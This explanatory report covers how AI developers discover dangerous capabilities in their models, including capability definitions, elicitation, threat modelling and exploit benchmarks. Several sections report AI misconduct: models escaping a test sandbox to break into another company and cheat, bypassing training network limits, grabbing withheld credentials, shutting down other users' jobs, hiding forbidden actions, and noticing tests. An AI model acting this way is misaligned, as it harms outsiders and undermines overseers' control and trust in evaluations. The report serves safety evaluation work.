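# How AI developers find out when and how their systems acquire dangerous capabilities

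## How AI systems come to have capabilities nobody specified

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, translate contracts, answer graduate-level questions in chemistry and operate a computer. Developers train these models on data rather than programming each ability, then test them to find out what they can do. Some of the resulting abilities could enable severe harm, either through human misuse or through the model's own actions. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers therefore try to determine which dangerous capabilities a model has, when it gained them during development and what produced them.

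### How training produces abilities

Engineers design a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units, and a procedure for training it. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training sets the billions of weights in a large model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, such models learn to perform tasks from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions. Training also determines which patterns the layers detect, such as edges in the early layers of an image model and faces in the deeper ones, and no engineer picks them. *Unexpected capabilities*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes such models as "grown, not built".

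The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a list of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this across an enormous body of text.

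Post-training is all the training after pretraining. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions, as a purely pretrained model might. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from a second model, which learns to predict the choices human raters make between pairs of answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, while earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. Models can therefore gain abilities well after the expensive pretraining stage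 has ended.

During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Researchers can test each checkpoint as they would a finished model, so a series of checkpoints is the closest thing to a record of how an ability developed.

A network trained only to predict text can acquire other abilities because they improve its predictions. If a document contains "23 + 34 =", the network could in principle have stored the answer. But there are a hundred million sums of two numbers below 10,000, and a network that carries out some procedure for adding will also predict the sums that its training text never spelled out. Training favours such a procedure wherever it lowers the prediction error. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) makes the general point that a network that must compress the statistics of a vast body of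 text benefits from representing the more abstract structure behind them, and researchers have found such representations in real models. Training text includes chess games, court judgments, laboratory protocols and descriptions of software flaws, and some grasp of each subject improves the predictions, though none of them is specified in the training objective. This explains why unspecified abilities arise, but a developer cannot use it to predict which ones a given training run will yield.

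Reinforcement learning on coding tasks has a similar side effect. The score depends only on whether the program passes its tests, but to pass them a model has to read unfamiliar code, find where it breaks, run it and revise it, much as a person looking for a security hole does. In April 2026, Anthropic's paper *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the company's new model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this. The paper attributed the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which it said had also made the model better at repairing flaws. Researchers call a capability emergent if smaller or earlier models lacked it and their results did not predict it, but they disagree about how often this really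 happens.

### What it means for a model to have a capability

People who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether a model "can write a working exploit". Drawing on a long debate about human abilities, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

To determine precisely whether a model can do X, an evaluator first chooses a set of queries, which are particular instances of the task, and defines success on each. The evaluator then chooses the prompt wording, the sampling method and the available tools, which together form the background conditions. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model has the capability if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across the queries whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed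 at X.

Here, "tried" describes a pattern in a model's answers, not will or intention, and an evaluator can check for it by changing the input. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the evaluator only rewords the question. A model instructed to always output 57 also gets the original question right, but it still answers 57 when the sum changes, so the evaluator doesn't count its answer as evidence about addition. Similarly, a model that refuses to write malware hasn't tried, so its refusal isn't evidence that it would fail if it did try.

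Memorised answers can lead an evaluator to overestimate a model's abilities. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding that GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so a high score on the set was weak evidence of causal reasoning. Carlini and colleagues used undiscovered software flaws as a test partly for this reason, since a model cannot have read about a flaw that nobody has found.

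The definition requires only *some* suitable set of conditions, so the strength of a failed test as evidence against a capability depends on how thoroughly the evaluators searched for better conditions. This search is called elicitation. Evaluators try to get a model to show its full capability by using prompts, tools, computing time or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the test result and the result that the best available elicitation would produce.

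Defining a capability as something a model would succeed at if it tried has a known problem. If training were so effective that a model would never attempt hate speech under any prompt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin propose adding a condition that the attempt must start from some action the model has a real probability of taking. The problem has mattered little for safety work so far, because they also cite evidence that ordinary further training easily undoes this kind of restraint and that suitable prompts get around it.

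Suppose that a model produces a working exploit once in 300 attempts. A program that picked tokens at random would also produce one eventually, and Harding and Sharadin use such a program to show why an isolated success proves little. An evaluator should check whether the attempts were at 300 different tasks or all at the same one. If the tasks were different, the model may be able to solve one of them every time, and rerunning that task would reveal this narrow but real capability. If the task was the same, the success rate is the relevant measure. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, treats capability as a probability of success with two cut-offs. Success is practically impossible below the lower cut-off and reliable above the upper one, and the tasks in between are the frontier of the model's learning. A rate of one in 300 would normally fall in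 between.

The upper cut-off depends on the harm. Harding and Sharadin allow that for some harmful outputs, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern. The cut-off also depends on how much time and effort each failed attempt takes. Suppose a model produces a working exploit once in 300 attempts on average. If an attacker can check each exploit automatically and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts give a chance of 1 − (299/300)^1000, or about 96%, of at least one success. The same success rate is of very little use if each failed attempt takes a month in a laboratory.

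When a model succeeds at a task only with a special tool, such as a program for inspecting software as it runs, whether it has the capability depends on what counts as "the model". Harding and Sharadin define the model as the trained network and count tools among the background conditions, so in their view the model does have the capability. They make an exception for very elaborate scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts), which they would treat as creating a new model. A developer can avoid this dispute by specifying in its claim the whole combination it tested. It should also give the tool to a much weaker model, because if that model succeeds too, the success is due mainly to the tool. A filter that blocks harmful output is likewise separate from the model. Even a perfect filter would remove the ability only from the product, and anyone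 who obtained the weights without the filter would have a model that kept the ability.

Success after a little further training is the hardest of these to judge, since training changes the weights and, strictly, makes a different model. Harding and Sharadin nonetheless count it as indirect evidence about the original model, which probably had the ability already if bringing it out took very little computation relative to the original training. They suggest using the amount of computation as a rough measure of how hard the ability is to elicit. The content of the extra training also matters, because many thousands of worked syntheses could teach a model chemistry, while a few dozen examples that show only the format of an answer could hardly do so.

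### Test scores, propensity and risk

A capability differs from a score on any one test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's definition and separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display on an occasion. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the same distinction in a formula from the theory of examinations:

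P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get harder. If a = 1 and θ = 2, the model succeeds 88% of the time on tasks of difficulty 0 and 12% of the time on tasks of difficulty 4. Its capability is the same in both cases, so a score is of little use for predicting how the model will do elsewhere unless we also know how difficult the questions were.

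Propensity is how likely a model is to use a capability in given circumstances. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use the word more widely, for any systematic tendency in behaviour. They point out that tendencies need different mathematics from capabilities, because more capability always helps on a task that requires it, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model might be offered a choice between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15), but an over-cautious model takes the sure $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, which is worth $5 on average. The researchers pushed six families of models towards either extreme of traits such as risk aversion, and found that measurements of capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. This result supports measuring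 the two separately, but the tests used easy multiple-choice questions and fairly harmless traits, so they don't show how often a model would misuse a dangerous skill.

Risk depends on the model, who has access to it, what safeguards are in place, what the attacker already has and how well the victim can defend itself. A model with a dangerous capability may pose little risk inside a secure laboratory but a great deal once anyone can download it.

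### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is one that could enable severe harm, through a person's misuse or the model's own actions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. To apply this test, the evaluator has to name the harm, the person or group attempting it and the obstacle that currently stops them. An impressive skill that doesn't weaken an obstacle is not dangerous by this test. The evaluator should measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.

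Cyber attacks have been limited mainly by the need for skilled labour, and nearly all of that work happens on computers, where a model can do it directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Models can also cause harm without a malicious user. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

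Building biological and chemical weapons takes materials and practical skill as well as knowledge, and a model supplies only the knowledge. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. However, a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI help had no significant effect on completing multi-stage work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for later ones. Both results could be right if, at least for novices, models have made the knowledge easier to get but left the laboratory work mostly as hard as before. A trained team with a laboratory already has the practical skill that novices lack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025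 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

Automated AI research is on the list because of its indirect effects. The supply of skilled researchers limits how fast AI development can go. A model that designs experiments and improves training methods harms nobody by doing that work, but it weakens this limit, which leaves less time to test each new model and prepare safeguards. Anyone who controlled or stole such a system could also build other dangerous capabilities faster.

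For each such area, a developer may set a capability threshold, a level at which it has said in advance that stronger safeguards are needed.

### Which, when and how

A developer may not know *which* dangerous capabilities its model has. Even if it does, it may not know *when* the model gained them, whether in pretraining or post-training, and between which checkpoints. Or it may not know *how* they arose, meaning which data, rewards or other choices caused them, such that changing those choices would have prevented them.

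A test can show that a model has a capability without showing when or how the model acquired it, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues took flaws that Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser, and measured how often each model could turn them into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which is close to the one-in-300 case above. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. This is strong evidence that Mythos Preview has the skill, but comparing two finished models cannot show when it developed. The result would look the same whether the skill formed during pretraining or in the last week of reinforcement learning. To find out, someone would have to run the same test on checkpoints from Mythos Preview's training. "General improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" is a plausible explanation of how the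 skill arose, but it doesn't identify any particular data or reward that Anthropic could leave out when training the next model to see whether the skill still appears.

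## Why incomplete knowledge of capabilities is treated as a central safety problem

In March 2026, Anthropic described a two-week project in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 searched Mozilla's Firefox browser for security flaws. The model found 22, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Anthropic then spent about $4,000 testing whether the model could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to run an attacker's code. It succeeded only in the two cases mentioned earlier. The company concluded that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gave defenders the advantage. A month later, it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues reported that the new model also gained partial control of the program in 29 more attempts during the rerun that produced its 181 exploits.

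### How large the jump was

Developers report a model's tests and safeguards in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a formal version of the Firefox test. Testers ran 250 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. In each trial, the model had to choose a promising flaw and write an exploit that copied a secret file, something code on an ordinary web page cannot do. If the 181 successes came from these 250 trials, as the similar set-up suggests, Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time.

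Mythos Preview had about ninety times as many successes as Opus 4.6, but that figure makes its skill look broader than it was. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, whichever crashes the model had started from. When the testers removed those two flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Overall, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and only unreliably.

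A broader test also showed a large jump. Carlini and colleagues ran the models on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause, from level 1 (a basic crash) to level 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, which limits what a compromised page can do to the rest of the computer, so the 181 exploits would not have been enough to take over a user's machine. In separate work, however, Mythos Preview combined four flaws in a web browser and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

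It is less clear how surprising this was. In the March post, Anthropic had also written that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long. It correctly predicted the direction but gave no date or size for the change. Its staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, before the post appeared. Carlini and colleagues describe their April results as findings from the past month, so most of the security testing probably happened while staff were already using the model.

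### The argument and where it comes from

Developers choose safeguards to fit the capabilities they know a model has. Nobody specifies those capabilities in advance, so developers have to discover them. Until they do, the safeguards may be too weak without their knowing it, and the model can do harm during training, in internal use or after a release that nobody can undo.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, was an early statement of the concern. It pointed out that a model's overall prediction error falls very regularly as developers add data, computing power and model size, while its specific abilities are hard to foresee. The regularity attracts investment in new models, and the developer of such a model "may not be aware of most of its (possibly harmful) capabilities".

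*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers could produce models skilled in deception, cyber attacks or weapons design "without actively seeking these capabilities", and should therefore test for them before deciding how to train, release and guard a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) called the unplanned appearance of dangerous capabilities the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem".

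The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, which means that "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment". In 2022 the worry was mainly that developers couldn't predict what a model would be able to do, but by 2026 it was also that testing the finished model might not reveal its capabilities.

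### Matching safeguards to capabilities

Many safeguards work only against one kind of harm. A filter that catches questions about growing viruses won't stop a model from breaking into a network. A developer that doesn't know its model can do this has little reason to build a safeguard against it.

Whether a developer releases a model can depend on what its testers find. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of what its testers had found about the model's capacity for cyber attacks, and offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for security work. According to Anthropic, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require this restriction. The review under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks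 remained low. If less thorough testing had missed the cyber capabilities, the policy alone would not have prevented a general release.

A developer could try to avoid depending on such discoveries by giving every new model the strongest safeguards available. This makes sense for the gravest harms. Suppose, hypothetically, that the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion if the model had a certain dangerous capability. They are worth adding if the chance that it has the capability exceeds 0.5% ($50 million divided by $10 billion). If testing leaves a 2% chance, the developer should add them without waiting for proof. The developers that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 reasoned similarly.

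The policy is harder to defend when the dangerous skill also has common good uses. Mythos Preview, for example, had become better at repairing security flaws as well as exploiting them. Anthropic plans to block many requests for exploits in its general releases, but it did not block them for its security partners, who needed the skill for defence. If developers released every model on the same terms as Mythos Preview, most people who could use the models well would have no access to them.

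"The strongest safeguards" must also be safeguards against something in particular. Some protections work without a list of harms: guarding the weights against theft, monitoring how people use the model, and widening access in stages. A developer with these in place doesn't need to know as much about its model, because it has a better chance of noticing trouble while few people have access, but it still has to recognise the trouble when it appears.

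### Capabilities nobody specified

A developer might still predict abilities that it didn't choose. Ganguli and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3, a family of models trained in several sizes, to show why this is difficult. Models with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right. A model with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small models would have seen almost no sign that the largest could add three-digit numbers.

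Sceptics answer that progress looks smooth on indices that combine many tests. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, has called Mythos Preview close to trend. But Anthropic reports faster progress on its adaptation of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from hundreds of tests into one score per model. Its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before, depending on where the analysts divided the series. Mythos Preview's score has a wide margin of error, because few of the tests are hard enough to measure it well. Anthropic also says that another reasonable selection of tests could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. This evidence is therefore too weak to establish whether Mythos Preview was far above trend.

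A model whose overall performance is exactly on trend could still have gained a dangerous skill abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues compare the situation to weather, since seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Suppose an index is the plain average of success rates on 100 tasks, one of which is writing exploits. If success on that task rises from 1% to 72% and nothing else changes, the index rises by only 0.71 percentage points. Someone watching only the index would miss a change that people responsible for computer security need to know about. The trend is useful for planning how often to test, but developers can't use it to predict which skills their next model will have.

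Testers also can't try every task. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play. Players found that the right inputs could get the game to discuss any topic, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do. Evaluators who tested it only as a fantasy game would have missed these other capabilities.

Some of the best-known evidence that developers don't know in advance what their models will be able to do dates from 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the *Financial Times*, "Until we go train that model, it's like a fun guessing game for us." Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, quote the remark and add that developers don't know what their systems can do until they test them, "and sometimes not even then". Anthropic's forecast of March 2026, that models would become good at exploits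 before long, was better than a guess. But a company with such a forecast still has to find out whether a particular model is already good at them, because it needs to know that when it decides whom to give access.

The argument also holds even if capabilities are predictable in principle, because a predictable skill is still a danger if nobody at the company predicted it. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges that researchers disagree about how many of the sudden jumps in capabilities are real.

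### Harm before discovery

A model in training already runs programs on real computers. Mythos Preview sometimes bypassed the network restrictions on its training environment and downloaded data that let it finish its task by a shortcut. Anthropic reports that the model tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case the company observed, the model used its access only to complete the task, but it could have used the same access to reach other people's systems.

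Internal use exposes more of the company. Early signs of Mythos Preview's strength led Anthropic to hold a 24-hour review before it opened the model to wide internal use, which it had never done before. A team ran about a dozen sets of checks, found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. During the internal use that followed, early versions of the model:

- searched for login credentials and got access to some that staff had deliberately withheld;
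- published an employee's technical material on a public website, against that employee's wishes;
- shut down every user's evaluation jobs of a certain kind when a researcher had asked it to end one.

Anthropic wrote of its decision to deploy the models, "We were not aware of the level of risk that these earlier models posed". The review had missed the worst behaviour partly because its automated tests could not imitate very long working sessions on networked computers. The behaviour was also rare. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, the model did something it appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, a review of 10,000 interactions has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one case (1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000).

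Models can also harm outsiders before they are released, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", explaining that incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it more uncertain.

A developer loses most of its ability to respond to problems once it publishes a model's weights. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can add a filter or withdraw the model on the day it learns of a problem, but it can do neither to copies that other people have downloaded. *Frontier AI Regulation* points out that a developer may learn how important it was to contain a model only after someone has released, reproduced or stolen it. People also get more out of the same weights over time. Users found, for instance, that asking a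 language model to reason step by step made it markedly better at some problems. A developer could test a model carefully on release day and still be wrong a year later about what it can do.

Many developers would argue that people learn what a model can do by releasing it. *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of its abilities. On this view, small early harms are acceptable because no laboratory could obtain the same knowledge. The internal incidents with Mythos Preview give this view some support. Anthropic learned through use what its review had missed, changed the model's training, and judged the risk manageable. But learning from use depends on the early harms being small and on the developer still being able to change or withdraw the model. The first misuse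 could instead be a successful attack on a hospital network, and a developer cannot withdraw a model whose weights are already public.

### Access, defences and propensity

Some critics accept all of this but think researchers pay too much attention to capabilities. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much of the responsibility for preventing misuse on defences outside the model.

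The Firefox case partly supports them. Mozilla had released fixes in Firefox 148 on 24 February, so the exploits from the April test would have failed against an up-to-date browser. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) also reports Mozilla's point that an attacker would have had to combine these flaws with others. External testers found similar limits. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert over ten hours, but the simulations lacked active defences. It did not complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with current patches.

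Defenders have to know what they are defending against. Suppose attackers use a model in 1,000 attempts, the model produces a working attack in 1% of them, and defences stop half of those, so five attacks get through. If a new model produces a working attack in 70% of attempts, the same defences let 350 through. They would have to stop 99.3% of working attacks to bring the number back down to five. A defender who doesn't know that the model's success rate has risen won't know how much better the defences have to be.

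More capable models can make attacks faster as well as more likely to succeed. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack on the Linux operating system that Mythos Preview built from publicly known, already patched flaws in under a day, for less than $2,000. Such work used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks for each flaw. An organisation that installs updates once a month may have been reasonably safe when attackers were that slow. It needs to know, preferably in advance, when attackers become faster, and a developer that has tested its model well can warn it.

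Developers need to measure a model's dangerous capabilities as well as its propensity to use them, even though a capability that is never used does no harm. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-behaved model it had released, but also the one likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk, because it was more skilled and users would give it more freedom. A model can also distort measurements of propensity more easily than measurements of capability. Anthropic found evidence in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests that the model had privately considered whether it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in use.

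Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own behaviour goes wrong. This cautious rule will overstate the danger in many cases, because such a model may be safe to release with tight access controls and good defences. Its advantage is that it doesn't rely on good behaviour that the developer can't verify.

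### False alarms and exaggerated claims

Developers can also overestimate a model. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. If the company had accepted the first reports, it might have concluded that its model was close to automating AI research.

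Outsiders can check very little of this. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so the researchers withheld the details and instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the files. Once they release a file, anyone can confirm that it existed in April, but until then no one can tell from the fingerprint whether the file describes a serious flaw or contains anything at all. Professional reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports, which is decent evidence that the flaws were serious. However, Anthropic hired those reviewers, and it benefits when people believe the models it sells are powerful.

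A false alarm mainly harms people who could have used the model. Mozilla could assign several engineering teams to Anthropic's reports, but Axios notes that many open-source projects have small teams and few security staff. Those projects may have the most to gain from a model that finds and repairs flaws, so a needless restriction leaves them exposed for longer. Repeated false alarms may also make governments slower to act on a real one.

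Governments face a version of this problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society open to serious harm. Better knowledge of what models can do would reduce both errors by exposing exaggerated claims and overlooked skills. Until then, it matters whether a decision can be reversed. Anthropic could give Mythos Preview to more people a month later if its fears proved exaggerated, but it could not have recalled the weights if it had published them. Irreversibility is a good reason for caution before publishing weights, but a much weaker reason to restrict a model that its developer can withdraw at any time.

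## Deciding which capabilities to look for, and searching beyond the list

Nobody can test a model on every task, so developers usually start from the harms they most want to prevent and work back to the abilities that would make those harms easier. Security specialists call this threat modelling, and it produces a list of capabilities to test. Developers need a more open-ended search to find capabilities that nobody thought to list.

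### From a route to harm to a test

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among large AI developers, a company first picks broad areas of danger, such as biological weapons. It then works with specialists on detailed scenarios, using past cases and projections of what models will be able to do, and designs its tests from those scenarios. An invented example from computer security shows the steps:

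1. Describe a route to harm, including who takes it. A small criminal group with ordinary programming skills wants to take over the computers of people who visit a web page. It plans to use a browser flaw that the maker has already fixed, because many people are slow to update.
2. Name the steps. The group has to pick a flaw, write an exploit for it, attract visitors to the page and escape arrest.
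3. Find the step that now stops people. Suppose the group has a 90% chance of picking a suitable flaw, a 2% chance of writing a working exploit, an 80% chance of attracting visitors and a 50% chance of escaping arrest. Its chance of managing all four is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.7%. Writing the exploit is the obstacle.
4. State the capability that would remove the obstacle. Here it is the ability to write a working exploit within a week, given a browser flaw and its fix. "Good at hacking" would be too vague to test.
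5. Choose proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. Evaluators could give the model old flaws in an isolated copy of the browser's software.

If a model raised the chance of writing the exploit from 2% to 70%, the group's overall chance of success would rise from 0.7% to about 25%. If it only made the web page irresistible, the overall chance would rise to 0.9%. Evaluators should therefore test the exploit step first. They also have to redo the analysis after a model removes an obstacle. Once exploits are easy, the weakest step is escaping arrest, and help with that could add another 25 percentage points.

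Such percentages are rough guesses, and the obstacle depends on who is attempting the harm. A group that already employs an exploit writer gains little from a model that writes exploits. The larger weakness is that people describe only the routes they already know. A model might make a new route practical, for instance by doing work that would take more labor than any human group could supply.

### What each type of assessment can show

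One of the three common types of assessment the Forum describes is the relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with older ones on standard tests. If the new model scores consistently lower than a model the developer has already judged safe without safeguards, the developer can treat it as safe too. If it scores about the same as an older model, the developer can infer that it needs similar safeguards. This method takes few resources, but developers learn little from it about a model that scores higher than all its predecessors. The Forum also warns that two models can get similar scores on general tests while one is better in a narrow, dangerous area.

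A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can remove an obstacle that experts think prevents a particular harm. If experts think that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making biological weapons, evaluators test whether the model can help novices complete laboratory procedures. If it can't, the obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model. If it can, other obstacles may still stop novices, so the developer either adds safeguards as a precaution or tests further. The conclusion may be wrong if the experts chose the wrong obstacle.

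In a threat simulation, people work through a safe version of a large part of the route, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates is the uplift. Evaluators don't have to guess which step is the obstacle, and they can use the result to estimate the risk and test safeguards. But these simulations are expensive because they can require many participants. If 5% of people succeed without the model and 10% succeed with it, a study needs about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

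Developers can try the three approaches from least to most expensive and stop when one gives a clear answer, although the Forum notes that in practice they often mix them.

### Whether a test measures what it is named after

A test has construct validity if it measures the capability it is named after. For ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks from four universities and research institutes, the better score to use depends on which capability the test is said to measure. In each task, a model has to exploit a particular known flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 through the intended flaw. The count of 157 is the better measure of whether the model can exploit a flaw someone gives it, and 226 is the better measure of whether it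 can break into the software at all.

A model's performance on one step towards causing harm may also be a poor guide to its performance on another. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored twelve commercial models on three measures of chemical and biological risk: knowledge, resistance to persistent attempts to get around their restrictions, and how usable their answers were when they complied. The correlations between these scores were weak to moderate (0.33 to 0.56), and they are imprecise because only twelve models were tested. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in resistance. Resistance depends on safeguards rather than capability as discussed so far, but the result is still a reason not to treat a knowledge quiz as a measure of overall danger.

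The same study checked its automated judge, a language model that graded the answers, against three human experts. The judge ranked the models in roughly the same order as the experts did, but on a 100-point scale it scored resistance 23.8 points too high and harmfulness 18.4 points too high. An answer that the judge scored at 70 for harmfulness would be at about 52 on the experts' scale, so a developer that had set its alarm at 60 on that scale would get a false alarm. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models.

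Scores on two tests can rise and fall together without the tests measuring the same skill, because larger language models do better on nearly everything. This is a problem for evaluators, who often defend a test by pointing out that its scores track those of related tests. Psychologists explain why people who do well on one test often do well on others by looking for a few hidden traits, called latent factors. When researchers apply the same statistics to language models, they tend to find one dominant factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis released more widely in 2026, Kearns (2025) found that this factor apparently reflects the model's size.

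Kearns proposed a model in which size affects capabilities, and capabilities in turn affect test scores, with some measurement error. When Kearns fitted it to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor no longer appeared. The model also predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than an existing method based on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its performance. The thesis used general benchmarks, so it doesn't establish whether any test of a dangerous capability is valid, but evaluators can apply the idea directly. For example, if scores on a biology quiz predict how well models plan laboratory work, the evaluator should check whether this still holds among models of about the same size. If it doesn't, the quiz may measure little more than size, and an evaluator relying on it could badly underestimate a small model whose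 developer had trained it heavily on laboratory data. Relative capability assessments are especially prone to this error because they use general tests as proxies for dangerous skills.

### ExploitBench, a test with partial credit

The proxy task in the invented example closely resembles the real one in Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026). *ExploitBench* uses 41 flaws, all now fixed, in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome and several other browsers. For each flaw, the model gets a version of V8 that still has it, along with the developers' later fix, and has to write an exploit. A program then checks for 16 separate abilities, arranged in five tiers.

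| Tier | What the model has achieved | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (lowest) | Reached the flawed part of the code | 2 |
| 4 | Triggered the flaw | 3 |
| 3 | Gained limited control inside the engine's own sandbox | 4 |
| 2 | Gained access to memory outside that sandbox | 5 |
| 1 (highest) | Took control of the program | 2 |

A program does the grading, with no human or language model involved. For the lower tiers, it compares how the flawed and repaired versions behave. For the higher tiers, it sets challenges that the exploit must answer, and repeats them under changed conditions so that an answer copied from an earlier run fails. Each model gets three trials of up to 300 turns per flaw. Anthropic ran its own models, and the benchmark's developers checked the results and transcripts.

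Six of the eight publicly available models reached tier 3 on at least some flaws, but only GPT-5.5 went further, reaching tier 2 on two flaws and passing one of the top-tier checks on one. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, took full control of the program on 21 of the 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues report that only one other model did so, on two flaws, using its developer's own scaffold.

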